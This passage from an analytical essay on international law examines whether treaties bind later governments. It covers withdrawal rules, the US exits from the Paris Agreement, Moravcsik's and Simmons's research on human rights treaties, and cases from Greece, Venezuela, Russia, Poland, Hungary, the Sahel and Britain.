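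South Africa's government gave notice in October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The year before, its duty to arrest the visiting Sudanese president, Omar al-Bashir, had clashed with the immunity he claimed as a head of state. In February 2017, a High Court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval before giving notice, because the constitution required that approval for joining. The government revoked the notice in March, but it could still ask parliament for approval later. The ruling protected parliament's role in the decision, so it would mainly constrain later governments that wanted to leave but lacked a majority.

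Most constitutions still lack such rules. In a larger set of 295 constitutions that Ginsburg cites, fewer than 20 per cent mention exit at all. Helfer counts 39 countries whose constitutions require the legislature to approve at least some withdrawals. Moldova's requires approval for all treaties, while Estonia's requires it for treaties on certain subjects, such as borders, military obligations and membership of international organisations. The constitutions of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Guatemala and Syria appear to let the executive withdraw from treaties without legislative approval.

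Even a strict domestic rule on withdrawal may not help if the executive ignores it. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a notice of withdrawal without further proof of authority, and other states rarely question whether a government has followed its own constitution. A withdrawal that broke domestic law could therefore still take effect internationally, unless a court acted during the notice period.

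### Retaliation and reputation

Other parties to a treaty can retaliate, but usually only after a breach, and sometimes only after a long legal case. Ginsburg points out that whether they choose to retaliate will depend on their politics at the time and on how powerful the offending state is, which the government that joined the treaty cannot know in advance. The longer that government wants the policy to last, the less certain it can be about how they will respond.

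A lawful withdrawal weakens the case for retaliation, because a state that leaves on proper notice breaks no rule. But the state loses whatever the other members owed it. This loss is serious in trade, where a country that leaves an agreement may face higher tariffs on its exports. The government in the pesticide example would lose less if its neighbours kept banning the chemical for their own reasons, because the river would still be clean when it reached the border.

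Treaties can be harder to leave when they tie several issues together. Ginsburg, drawing on the legal scholar Rachel Brewster, notes that a state may have to give up a whole package of provisions to escape one of them, and that leaving one treaty can affect others linked to it. If the pesticide ban were part of a treaty that also guaranteed irrigation water, farmers who wanted the chemical back might still oppose withdrawal.

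Leaving a treaty can also damage a country's reputation with a wider audience, including investors and governments outside the treaty. The damage may come years later, in negotiations on other subjects. A new government can try to limit it by blaming its predecessor for a promise the new government never supported. Foreign governments may accept this excuse, especially if the new government announced its plans before the election. But they may resent a withdrawal even when they expect it. France's allies knew it intended to leave NATO's integrated military structure in 1966 and still reacted angrily. If a country's parties take turns joining and leaving, others may also trust its promises less, whichever party is in office.

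### Treaties that somebody will fight for

Outside pressure works better when people at home have something to lose. Nzelibe argues that treaties adopted without a domestic fight are the most likely to collapse, although lawyers usually regard broad agreement as a strength. He mainly compares trade agreements with investment treaties. Trade agreements have often divided exporters from protected industries and passed legislatures by narrow margins, but the world trading system had survived many unwelcome rulings by the time he wrote. Investment treaties often passed with hardly any opposition, and several governments left or renegotiated them after losing cases. His third example is the International Criminal Court, which some African governments turned against.

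He suggests that a fight might strengthen a treaty in two ways. It may discourage half-hearted supporters, leaving only groups with a long-term interest in the treaty. It may also teach those groups to work together, which they can do again when a later government threatens to leave. Treaties that pass easily tend to have many scattered beneficiaries and no identifiable losers at the start. When a ruling shows who loses, the losers organise and few people defend the treaty.

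The evidence does not establish that the fight over adopting a treaty is what makes it last. Trade agreements also differ from investment treaties in how reciprocal they are. A country that raises tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, but a poor country that seizes a foreign company's assets has little reason to expect the same treatment, because the rich country's own constitution may forbid it. Nzelibe includes this difference in his explanation, so his comparison cannot show whether trade agreements lasted because of how governments adopted them or because leaving would bring retaliation. A better comparison would hold reciprocity constant. His claim is also limited to treaties that impose unexpected burdens, so the many uncontested treaties that require little of anyone are not evidence against it.

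Some cases fit this explanation poorly. In 1972 the bill to take Britain into the European Communities passed its main vote in the House of Commons by only eight votes, and a referendum on membership followed in 1975. Britain left in 2020 even though membership had well-organised supporters. The trading system has also proved less sturdy than it looked when Nzelibe wrote. The United States has remained in the World Trade Organization, but it blocked the appointment of judges to the organisation's appeals body, which left that body unable to hear cases from December 2019.

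The argument is more convincing about who benefits from a treaty. Nzelibe (2011) concludes in an earlier article, *Strategic Globalization*, that a treaty will last through several changes of government only if it benefits some of the opposition's own supporters, because a hostile successor can undermine it without leaving. In the pesticide case, the government might include payments to farmers who switch crops. The opposition could then lift the ban only by taking money from some of its own voters. However, every concession to opponents makes the treaty less like the one the government wanted.

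### How often states leave

States do withdraw from treaties, but not often. They withdrew more than 1,500 times between 1945 and 2004 from about 5,400 multilateral agreements (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). That is fewer than one exit for every three agreements, even though each agreement had several members that could have left.

Exits from international organisations are fewer and better studied. A dataset of 493 organisations includes about 200 exits since 1945. A statistical analysis of these cases found that states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had moved away from those of other members, when other states had already left, and when fewer members were democracies. The analysis also found that nationalism was not the main driver.

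A low rate of withdrawal is weak evidence that treaties bind later governments. A government may also stay in a treaty because it agrees with the policy or because it can ignore the treaty without leaving.

### The United States and the Paris Agreement

American membership of the Paris Agreement tested most of these constraints within ten years. President Barack Obama joined in September 2016 without asking the Senate, where he had no prospect of winning the two-thirds vote needed to approve a treaty. American negotiators had made this possible by keeping legally binding emissions targets out of the agreement. In the final hours of the talks, they insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a line about rich countries adopting emissions targets. The terms that allowed Obama to join without the Senate also left his successors with fewer legal obligations.

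The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Donald Trump won the presidential election. Members could not give notice of withdrawal for three years, and withdrawal then took another year. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but his government could not give formal notice until November 2019, and the exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, also without Senate approval, and the country was outside the agreement for only 107 days. If the notice period had been fifteen months instead of twelve, Biden could have cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

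Trump could have taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement sooner by withdrawing from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty to which the agreement belongs. A state that leaves the convention also leaves the agreement, and in 2017 this would have taken one year. The long delay therefore depended partly on Trump's willingness to stay in the convention.

The Paris Agreement's exit terms kept the United States a member for almost all of Trump's first term, but they did not stop his administration from reversing the climate policy that membership was supposed to support. In June 2019 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the Clean Power Plan, Obama's main regulation on emissions from power stations. The agreement had no penalty for missing a target, and no American court treated it as a reason to keep the plan.

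The second US exit from the Paris Agreement was quicker. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The three-year waiting period had expired during Biden's term, so the United States only had to give one year's notice, and it left on 27 January 2026.

That month Trump also decided to withdraw the United States from the 1992 convention. The Senate had approved it with hardly any opposition, so in Nzelibe's terms it was a treaty adopted without a fight. Yet the country's membership survived Trump's first term and has lasted more than three decades, far longer than either period of membership in the Paris Agreement. Trump did not seek the Senate's consent to leave. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States is still a party and cannot leave before January 2027.

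Only members of the UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so once the US exit from the convention takes effect, a later president who wanted to return to Paris would have to rejoin the convention first. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 approval would still cover this, while others think two thirds of the Senate would have to vote for it again. If a new vote is necessary, the two-thirds rule could make it harder for the United States to return, even though it did not prevent the exit.

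## Do new democracies join human rights treaties to bind future governments?

Human rights treaties are a good place to test Moravcsik's prediction that new democracies are the most eager to bind their successors, because governments have little reason to join these treaties in exchange for other countries' compliance. As Hathaway (2007) observes in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, no state would threaten to torture its own citizens in retaliation for torture elsewhere. By contrast, when President Obama joined the Paris Agreement, he may have hoped to bind his successors, but he also wanted other countries to cut their emissions.

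### Positions on the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights protects civil and political rights. Members of the Council of Europe negotiated it in 1949 and 1950, and it came into force in 1953. People can now use it to take their own government to a court in Strasbourg, but in 1950 governments disagreed about whether to allow this.

Moravcsik coded each government's position on two proposed provisions: compulsory jurisdiction, which would make every member accept the rulings of an independent court, and individual petition, which would make every member let individuals and private groups bring cases. He counted a government as a supporter only if it wanted both to be mandatory, since a court constrains a state very little if the state can refuse to recognise it or if victims cannot bring cases to it.

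He then grouped states by how long they had been continuously democratic. Established democracies had been democratic since before 1920, and new democracies since some date between 1920 and 1950. Foreign occupation did not count as a break, but a domestic dictatorship did, so the wartime Vichy regime places France among the new democracies.

| Group | Wanted both provisions to be mandatory | Opposed at least one |
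|---|---|---|
| New democracies | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
| Established democracies | Belgium | Denmark, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Not yet stable democracies | None | Greece, Turkey |

Some of these entries are uncertain. Belgium opposed mandatory enforcement until late in the talks, and Luxembourg sometimes abstained. West Germany took an active part but had no vote. Moravcsik also groups Spain and Portugal with Greece and Turkey, but both were dictatorships outside the Council and took no part in the talks, so they provide no evidence for the test.

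The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Seven supporters chosen at random from the thirteen democracies would include all six new ones only about once in 245 times. The more serious doubt is whether the countries are classified correctly. Moravcsik argues that reclassifying a borderline case such as France would not undermine the result, and he is right about France alone, since the pattern would still arise by chance only about once in 61 times. But Ireland and Iceland are doubtful too, because neither was recovering from a dictatorship as Italy, Austria and West Germany were. If France, Ireland and Iceland are all counted as established, the supporters are the three remaining new democracies and four of the ten established ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

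Moravcsik treats Greece and Turkey as too unstable to bind themselves, because the Greek civil war had only just ended, the army was powerful in both countries, and both later returned to dictatorship. Simmons, in *Why Commit?*, objects that negotiators in 1950 may not have foreseen that return. She also doubts that researchers can reliably distinguish a government too unstable to want a court from one that badly needs it.

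The table's neat division between old and new democracies comes mainly from their positions on the court. Governments' real views on individual petition are harder to determine because, by the time they discussed it, they could see that it would probably be optional. Only Britain, Greece and perhaps the Netherlands were clearly sceptical of it.

Both provisions became optional in the final text, so a government that had wanted a court in order to bind its successors could accept the court's jurisdiction on its own. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, a study of regional human rights courts, points out that Italy and France did not do so until 1973 and 1974. Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had opposed a compulsory court, accepted its jurisdiction between 1953 and 1958, and Britain did in 1966. This fits the lock-in account poorly, because Italy and France passed up the protection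 when their democracies were newest.

### What delegates and ministers said

The positions do not show why some governments wanted a strong court. In the Council of Europe's assembly, the Convention's supporters most often argued that it would protect democracy against the totalitarian right and left. Its chief French advocate, Pierre-Henri Teitgen, named fascism, Hitlerism and communism as the main threats. He asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if the fascists who murdered the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti in 1924 had faced an international trial. An Italian delegate, Benvenuti, said that preventing totalitarian movements mattered most where democracy was not yet firmly established.

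These fears had a basis, since the French Communist Party was then winning more votes than any other party in France. Most supporters of the treaty thought that if such a party took power and abolished democratic rights, a ruling from abroad would alert people at home, who would then resist. They did not expect foreign governments to intervene.

Some supporters were also thinking about their neighbours. In 1949, the year he became West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer told Teitgen that European integration was needed to restrain Germany. Teitgen later recalled that this was enough to persuade him to work for the Council of Europe. Insofar as France wanted a court to keep Germany democratic, it was trying to bind another country's future governments. Moravcsik concludes that domestic self-interest mattered more, but the speeches he quotes do not show how much weight the French government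 gave to each aim.

They were also public speeches, and politicians may give attractive reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The confidential records in Moravcsik's study come only from Britain, which opposed both provisions. In 1950 the Foreign Office told the Cabinet that British law already matched the draft Convention in all but a few trivial cases. Ministers and officials objected to the court anyway. One brief warned that individual petition would encourage "Communists, crooks, and cranks of every type" to bring cases. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told his negotiators to veto mandatory petition even if no other country agreed.

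Britain signed once both provisions were optional, mainly because ministers feared a revival of totalitarian government on the Continent. They also sought a right to leave on six months' notice because they expected a future government might come under pressure to accept the court. Moravcsik found no sign in the British debates that anyone thought Britain itself might need protection from extremists in power.

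The British records support his explanation of why a secure democracy stays out, but they cannot show whether French or Italian ministers privately feared losing power. Cabinet papers from Paris or Rome would be a better test of why new democracies wanted the court.

British reluctance may also have had a legal cause. Simmons argues that common-law systems, which develop largely through the decisions of their own judges, are especially resistant to rules from outside. But this cannot explain the whole European pattern, because Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden also opposed mandatory enforcement, though none of them has common law, and Ireland, which does, supported it.

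### Six United Nations treaties

Moravcsik suggested that his theory might apply outside Europe. Simmons tested this with data on countries around the world from 1976, when the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights came into force. Her study covers this covenant and five other UN treaties, on economic and social rights, discrimination against women, racial discrimination, children's rights and torture.

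For each year, she gave a country 0 if it had done nothing about a treaty, 1 if it had signed and 2 if it had ratified. Most of the treaties also had optional commitments, such as letting individuals complain to a UN committee, and each earned extra points. Under the civil and political rights covenant, a country could score up to 6.

She compared non-democracies with three groups of democracies. The first had been continuously democratic since the First World War, and the second since 1945 or independence. The third, her transitional group, consisted of countries that were highly democratic in the year in question but had not always been so since 1945. A positive number in the table means the group tended to commit more deeply than non-democracies. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 10 per cent level or better.

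| Treaty | Democratic since the First World War | Democratic since 1945 or independence | Transitional democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and political rights | 1.39* | 0.59* | 0.38* |
| Economic and social rights | 0.55 | 0.86* | 0.16 |
| Discrimination against women | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| Racial discrimination | 0.92* | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Children's rights | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Torture | 0.55* | 0.15 | 0.66* |

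If transitional democracies were the most eager to bind their successors, the last column would have the largest number in each row. For civil and political rights, the order is reversed. The children's rights treaty has the expected order, but none of its three numbers is statistically significant. Only the results for the torture convention give the idea any support, and there the number for transitional democracies exceeds the number for the oldest democracies by less than the margin of error.

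Simmons also tried measuring political uncertainty by how much a country's democracy score had varied since 1945 and by how much it had improved over the previous five years. Neither measure had a clear effect on commitment to the civil and political rights covenant.

Other factors predicted commitment better. Left-wing governments committed more deeply to five of the six treaties, while countries with a British legal heritage tended to commit less. For all six treaties, a country's commitment also rose with the average commitment in its region. Simmons found no link between commitment and receiving aid or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, so she attributes the regional pattern to socialisation, in which governments adopt the standards of those around them.

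That interpretation is open to question. In a study of more than 160 countries, Hathaway also found that states were more likely to ratify when others in their region had. The effect was no longer statistically significant once she controlled for region. Neighbouring countries may join the same treaties because they share a history or have similar economies, without persuading one another to join.

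Simmons's results are stronger evidence against lock-in through UN treaties than against lock-in through treaties in general. UN committees can review complaints and make recommendations but cannot issue binding judgments. A government that fears a coup gains little from a committee that the generals could ignore, so it might see little reason to join UN treaties but still want to join a treaty with a court that can issue binding judgments.

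### International organisations and regional courts

Mansfield and Pevehouse studied international organisations more broadly. According to *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, they argued in 2006 and 2008 that joining an organisation gives a democratising state more to lose by abandoning reform, and shows people at home and abroad that the government intends to continue reforming. They found that democratising states joined more organisations on average than other states.

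Many of these organisations, however, have nothing to do with democracy. The data include the International Office of Epizootics, which deals with animal diseases, and a school for senior technicians in hydraulic and rural engineering. Membership of either would do little to stop a government from cancelling elections.

Hafner-Burton, Pevehouse and Mansfield narrowed the test in 2015 to organisations with some kind of human rights programme, and scored each one on how legally demanding it was. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* calls this an improvement but objects that the category is still too broad, because it includes NATO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, alongside the human rights courts.

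*Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* instead examines when states accepted the jurisdiction of a human rights court. This is a real transfer of power, since judges can then publicly rule that the government has broken the law. The study covers 41 members of the Council of Europe from 1950 to 1998, after which acceptance was no longer optional. It also covers 29 members of the Organization of American States, which could accept the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, from 1969 to 2004. For comparison, it tracks when members of the two organisations ratified the UN's civil and political rights covenant, which protects nearly the same rights but has no court.

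The results for the Americas fit the lock-in account well. No government accepted the court while its country was firmly authoritarian, and few did so at the highest levels of democracy. Governments were clearly more likely to accept it when their countries had become more democratic over the previous two to five years. Uruguay accepted the court about seven weeks after its first elected president in twelve years took office, Chile after five months and Argentina after nine.

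In Europe the evidence is weaker. The chance that a government would accept the court was close to zero under authoritarian rule and rose with democracy, but it fell only slightly among the most democratic states. The estimated effect of recent improvements in democracy was too uncertain for a firm conclusion. Some cases do fit the lock-in explanation. Spain accepted the court in 1979, four years after Franco died, and Poland and Czechoslovakia accepted it within two years of their first elections after communism. But a protocol that would make the court compulsory opened for ratification in 1994, during the eastern European transitions, so it is hard to separate the effect of becoming democratic from pressure by the Council.

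The covenant shows no such pattern in either region. Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria, Romania and the Soviet Union all ratified it under communist rule, and Panama ratified it in 1977 under the military ruler Omar Torrijos. The United States, Canada, the Bahamas, Jamaica and Belize also ratified it, although none had accepted the Inter-American Court. This contrast is the best quantitative evidence that lock-in was a motive, because a government that wanted only to please a foreign audience could have ratified only the covenant.

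However, the five countries that ratified the covenant but stayed out of the court all have a British legal heritage. The study controls for this, but it has few cases for separating the effect of a long democratic history from that of a common-law tradition. Costa Rica, another of the region's most democratic countries, has no British legal heritage and accepted the court. The reluctance of the old democracies in the Americas may therefore be due more to their legal systems than to confidence in their stability.

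### Binding successors or impressing outsiders

Even a clear link between democratic transitions and courts would not show that governments wanted to bind their successors. A new government may also expect outside rewards, such as aid, trade or membership of an organisation. Hathaway notes that states wishing to join the European Union must first join the European Convention. She argues that new regimes have the most to gain from such rewards, since they have no record of their own and want to distance themselves from their predecessors. This explanation implies that new dictatorships should be as interested in joining as new democracies.

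In her data from 1972 to 2003, a regime no more than ten years old was two to four times as likely as an older one to ratify a given human rights treaty in any year. But she measured a regime's age and its level of democracy separately and did not test whether being new had a greater effect for democracies, so her results fit both explanations.

Optional enforcement clauses might help show whether governments join treaties to bind themselves or to gain publicity, because the clauses constrain a government further but probably bring little extra publicity. Hathaway's results are mixed. New regimes were between 2.6 and 4 times as likely to accept the protocol that lets individuals complain under the civil and political rights covenant. She found no statistically significant difference for the equivalent clauses of the torture convention, but only about 40 states had accepted them, which makes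 a real effect hard to detect.

Hathaway's findings on torture also suggest why some dictatorships join. Among the most democratic states, each one-point rise on a three-level scale of torture was associated with a roughly 30 per cent lower chance of ratifying the convention. Among the least democratic, worse torture did not significantly reduce the chance. She argues that democratic governments expect their own courts and legislatures to hold them to the treaty, while dictators do not. A dictator can therefore gain whatever goodwill the treaty brings with little risk of being held to it, so ratification alone is poor evidence that a government wants to be bound.

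The International Criminal Court, which can prosecute individuals for atrocities, raises a similar problem. Moravcsik sees the negotiations that created it as partial support for his theory, because three established democracies, the United States, France and Israel, caused the most difficulty. But all three had recently intervened abroad, and a government that expects to send troops into combat has reason to avoid the court whatever it thinks of its successors. According to *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, Chapman and Chaudoin found in 2012 that states that joined had experienced less internal violence beforehand than states that stayed out. If the main motive were to restrain violent successors, countries with a history of violence should have been more likely to join.

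Signalling is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because the embarrassment of defying a court makes a new president's promise believable and would also deter a successor. *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty* treats lock-in and signalling as one hypothesis, so its statistics cannot show which one motivated a particular government.

Some individual cases fit the idea that new democracies join to bind future governments, though foreign approval may also have been a motive. Guatemala accepted the Inter-American Court in 1987, a year after Vinicio Cerezo became its first democratically elected president in twenty years. The army was strongly resisting his efforts to improve human rights, so his government had an obvious domestic opponent to fear. In Bulgaria, the former communists won the election of 1990, but the country accepted the European Court only in 1992, under its first openly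 anti-communist prime minister. He had reason to fear the communists' return, but also to seek favour in western Europe. Panama's government accepted the Inter-American Court in 1990, shortly after the United States had removed the dictator Manuel Noriega by force, so it may have been thinking of Washington as much as of its own army.

New democracies that accept a strong court therefore plausibly do so to bind their successors, particularly where they face a hostile army or party. There is much less reason to think this of governments that ratify UN treaties that lack effective enforcement. Even for the courts, the evidence comes mainly from timing and public statements, which rarely show whether a government cared more about binding its successors or about its reputation abroad.

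## Did human rights treaties hold when hostile governments came to power?

A government that accepts a human rights court to bind its successors may still fail to bind them. A treaty prevents a reversal if a hostile government leaves the policy in place for as long as it holds power, but only delays one if that government eventually reverses the policy. A delay can become permanent if the government loses office before it can act, so the same treaty terms may save a policy in one country and only postpone its end in another.

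### Greece after the 1967 coup

On 21 April 1967, a few weeks before a scheduled election, army officers seized power in Greece. They suspended parts of the constitution and arrested more than six thousand opponents. Greece had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1953, so the new regime was bound to hold free elections and not to torture prisoners. But earlier Greek governments had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction or the right of individual petition, so prisoners had to rely on another member government to bring a case.

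Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands did so that September, though none of them had a direct interest in the dispute. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints, spent two years on the case and found systematic torture. In the Council of Europe's *Resolution DH (70) 1 of the Committee of Ministers* (1970), the other governments agreed that Greece had violated nine articles of the Convention and the right to free elections in its First Protocol. By then the junta had dismissed the Commission's report as "null and void" and left the Council of Europe. It withdrew on 12 December 1969, as it was about to lose a vote on its expulsion.

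Greece's denunciation of the Convention took effect only after six months, so Greece remained answerable for anything it did before 13 June 1970. In April 1970 the three Scandinavian governments brought a second case, over the trial of 34 opponents of the regime. Greece refused to cooperate, and the Commission gave up in October. The regime executed none of the 34, but it is unclear whether the case was a reason for that.

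The Convention did not bring back elections. The dictatorship lasted until July 1974, when it collapsed after failing to respond to Turkey's invasion of Cyprus. Treatment of prisoners may have improved sooner. In November 1969, on the day the Commission adopted its report, the junta agreed to let the Red Cross inspect its prisons, and torture declined afterwards. James Becket, an American lawyer who had documented torture in Greece for Amnesty International, thought the proceedings had clearly restrained the authorities. But he was close to the campaign, and the Red Cross agreement soon lapsed.

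The delegates who designed the Convention in 1950 had expected a ruling from abroad to rouse people at home. But the Greek regime censored the press, and the large demonstrations took place in other countries. Max Sørensen, the Commission's president, believed that the other governments had threatened expulsion too early. He thought they could have used Greece's dependence on the European Community for trade and on the United States for arms to extract concessions while it was still a member of the Council of Europe. The historian Effie Pedaliu replies that the junta was never willing to stop its abuses. If she is right, keeping Greece in the Council would have achieved little.

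Greece rejoined the Council in November 1974, four months after the junta fell.

### Venezuela and Russia

Venezuela was a harder test of a treaty's strength because it had accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction in 1981. Its 1999 constitution, adopted under President Hugo Chávez, gave human rights treaties constitutional rank. But Chávez wanted courts that would not obstruct him. In 2008 the Inter-American Court ordered Venezuela to reinstate judges it had wrongly dismissed. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal declared the judgment unenforceable and asked the government to withdraw from the American Convention on Human Rights. The tribunal also refused to enforce the Inter-American Court's 2011 ruling that the opposition politician Leopoldo López must be allowed to run for office.

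Chávez gave notice of withdrawal from the Convention in September 2012, and Venezuela left a year later. The treaty had produced rulings that the opposition could cite, but it had not protected the judges or López. Its high rank in domestic law was of little use once the government's allies controlled the court that interpreted it. In 2019 Juan Guaidó, whom many foreign governments recognised as interim president, deposited a new ratification, but he did not control the state. Euronews' *Venezuela kilép a Nemzetközi Büntetőbíróságból* (2026) reported in July that Venezuela was also leaving the International Criminal Court, which it accused of geographical bias.

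Russia ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1998, under Boris Yeltsin, and stayed in it for many years under Vladimir Putin. Putin's government often paid the compensation ordered by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg without correcting the abuses behind the cases. In 2015 a new law let Russia's Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. In 2017 the Constitutional Court rejected an award of almost €1.9 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

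Russia's moratorium on executions did last. Russia had signed a protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime but never ratified it. In 2009 the Constitutional Court extended the moratorium, partly because a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, even before ratifying it. However, Putin had himself spoken against the death penalty, so the moratorium did not face a determined opponent.

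Other members of the Council of Europe were reluctant to penalise Russia. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's assembly suspended its delegates' voting rights. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the assembly restored the rights in 2019. The Council expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a day after Russia announced that it was leaving. The European Convention on Human Rights continued to apply to Russia until 16 September 2022. The European Court of Human Rights can still judge acts committed before that date, but Russia passed a law against carrying out the judgments. Expulsion penalised the government, but it also took away Russians' right to complain to the Court about anything the government did later.

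### Poland and Hungary under European courts

Poland and Hungary are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, but they also belong to the European Union. The EU's Court of Justice can order a government to suspend a law while a case continues and can fine it for refusing. The EU can also withhold money. These powers go well beyond those of an ordinary human rights treaty.

Hungary and Poland both tried to replace judges by lowering their retirement age, with different results. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary cut the age from 70 to 62, starting in 2012. The Court of Justice ruled against it that November, but by then the government had filled many of the senior posts, and many of the judges took compensation instead of returning. In 2018 Poland's Law and Justice government cut the age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed about a third of them. This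 time the Court of Justice issued an interim order in October, before judging the case, and the Polish parliament voted the following month to reinstate the judges.

The comparison suggests that speed matters, although the two governments differed in other ways. Orbán's two-thirds majority let him amend the constitution, which Law and Justice could not do. The Strasbourg court was slower than either, ruling in 2016 that Hungary had wrongly removed András Baka as head of its Supreme Court, more than four years after he lost the post. He received compensation but did not get the job back.

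Financial pressure had a more limited effect. In 2021 the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges. Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with another. Law and Justice lost its majority in the October 2023 election, and four months later the European Commission made up to €137 billion in EU funds available to Poland. The new government has struggled to undo its predecessor's changes, partly because two successive presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto or delay its bills. A hostile government can lock in its own policies, and treaty membership does not automatically remove them.

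The EU suspended €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary in December 2022. Orbán's government passed some judicial reforms, and a year after the suspension the Commission released about €10 billion of other money it had been withholding. Critics suspected the Commission of buying Orbán's cooperation over Ukraine. In 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million over its treatment of asylum seekers, plus €1 million for each day of delay, but the government accepted the loss and kept the policy.

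Orbán lost power in the election of 12 April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, had promised to recover the frozen funds. The penalties may therefore have helped the opposition, but their effect is hard to separate from other influences on voters. Népszava's *Taking Stock* (2026) describes durably rebuilding the rule of law as even more difficult than winning the election.

### Leaving the International Criminal Court

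Hungary's withdrawal from the International Criminal Court was cancelled before it took effect, which shows how a delay can save a treaty commitment. Members must arrest people named in the court's warrants. In April 2025 Orbán nevertheless hosted Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was subject to one, and announced during the visit that Hungary would leave the court. Hungary gave formal notice on 2 June, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025), and its exit was due to take effect exactly one year later. ASIL's *Hungary Withdraws from International Criminal Court* points out that Hungary still had a duty to arrest suspects in the meantime.

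Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court* reports that members voted 133 to 37 on 27 May 2026 to stay in the court. Magyar's government cancelled Hungary's withdrawal notice two days later, four days before the deadline. If Orbán had sent the notice when he announced the decision, Hungary would have left before the election. Magyar could then have rejoined, but the court might have lacked jurisdiction over crimes committed while Hungary was out.

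The military governments that took power in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger in coups between 2020 and 2023 are withdrawing their countries from the International Criminal Court. They called it "a tool of neocolonial repression" (The Straits Times, *ICC confirms Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger move to leave court*, 2026). All three are fighting Islamist insurgencies, and rights groups have accused both the armies and the militants of atrocities, so the juntas have reason to fear prosecution.

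In September 2025 the Sahel juntas declared that they were leaving the International Criminal Court at once. Al Jazeera's *تحالف الساحل يغادر المحكمة الجنائية الدولية* reports that they did not deposit formal notices until June 2026, which keeps them in the treaty until June 2027. The court can pursue crimes committed before then, and it has been investigating Mali since 2013 at the request of an earlier Malian government. But it has no police, and it will struggle if Mali's authorities refuse to help. A later government could also cancel the notices, as Hungary's did, but none of the juntas has to face an election before the withdrawals take effect.

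### The British dispute

Britain's membership of the European Convention on Human Rights is under threat even though no government hostile to it has taken office. The Conservatives and Reform UK, a party to their right, both promise to leave, mainly because the Convention can prevent deportations. The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, requires the party's candidates to pledge support for leaving, according to Storey's *Tory candidates standing in next general election must pledge to leave ECHR*. In November 2026 the party asked its sitting MPs to sign the same pledge, according to PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (2026). The pledge is itself a commitment device, because it makes it harder for Conservative MPs to change their minds once in government.

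The Labour government wants to stay in the Convention, but it has tried to loosen the obligations that its opponents dislike. LBC's *ECHR members to agree new interpretation of laws for tackling illegal migration* describes a push by several states for a new reading of the articles banning inhuman treatment and protecting family life. The Council of Europe's ministers agreed a declaration to this effect in Chișinău on 15 May 2026. Wheeler (2026), in *ECHR derangement syndrome*, defends this approach, arguing that the Convention's restraints on deportation are modest and that governments already negotiate over how to comply with rulings. In her view, reform could prevent a later exit. It could also mean that Britain remains a member but weakens some of the rights that membership was meant to protect.

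The obstacles to Britain leaving the European Convention on Human Rights are mostly political. The Convention requires only six months' notice, a term British ministers asked for in 1950. Parliament would have to repeal the Human Rights Act to end the Convention's effect in domestic law, and the Good Friday Agreement, which ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland, relies on the Convention. Reform's leader, Nigel Farage, accepts that renegotiating that agreement would take years, according to Reporter.gr's *Φάρατζ*. Voters opposed leaving by 46 to 29 per cent in YouGov's *What do Britons really think about leaving the ECHR?*, but a party can win an election without majority support for each of its policies.

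### Do treaties improve practice on average?

Cases like these attract attention because the government fought the treaty openly. Statistical studies can also detect quiet compliance, but they have to account for screening, since governments that join a treaty may already be more willing to respect rights.

Beth Simmons's 2009 book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* is the best-known study to find an effect. She argued that a treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue and encourage them to organise. Countries that would have improved anyway may be more likely to join, so she predicted each country's ratification from characteristics such as its legal tradition and its neighbours' ratifications, then tested whether predicted ratification was followed by better practice. The effects were strongest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies,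 where people had abuses to challenge and some freedom to challenge them. Her method is valid only if neighbours' ratifications affect a country's conduct solely through its own decision to join, which is doubtful if a whole region is becoming more liberal for other reasons.

In 2013, Yonatan Lupu estimated each government's general attitude to treaties from its record of joining others, then compared members of a human rights treaty with non-members whose attitudes were similar. He found that joining the UN convention on discrimination against women was followed by better protection of women's rights, but he found no comparable improvement for the convention against torture. The comparison cannot account for differences that don't show up in a government's treaty record, such as a recent change of mind about one right.

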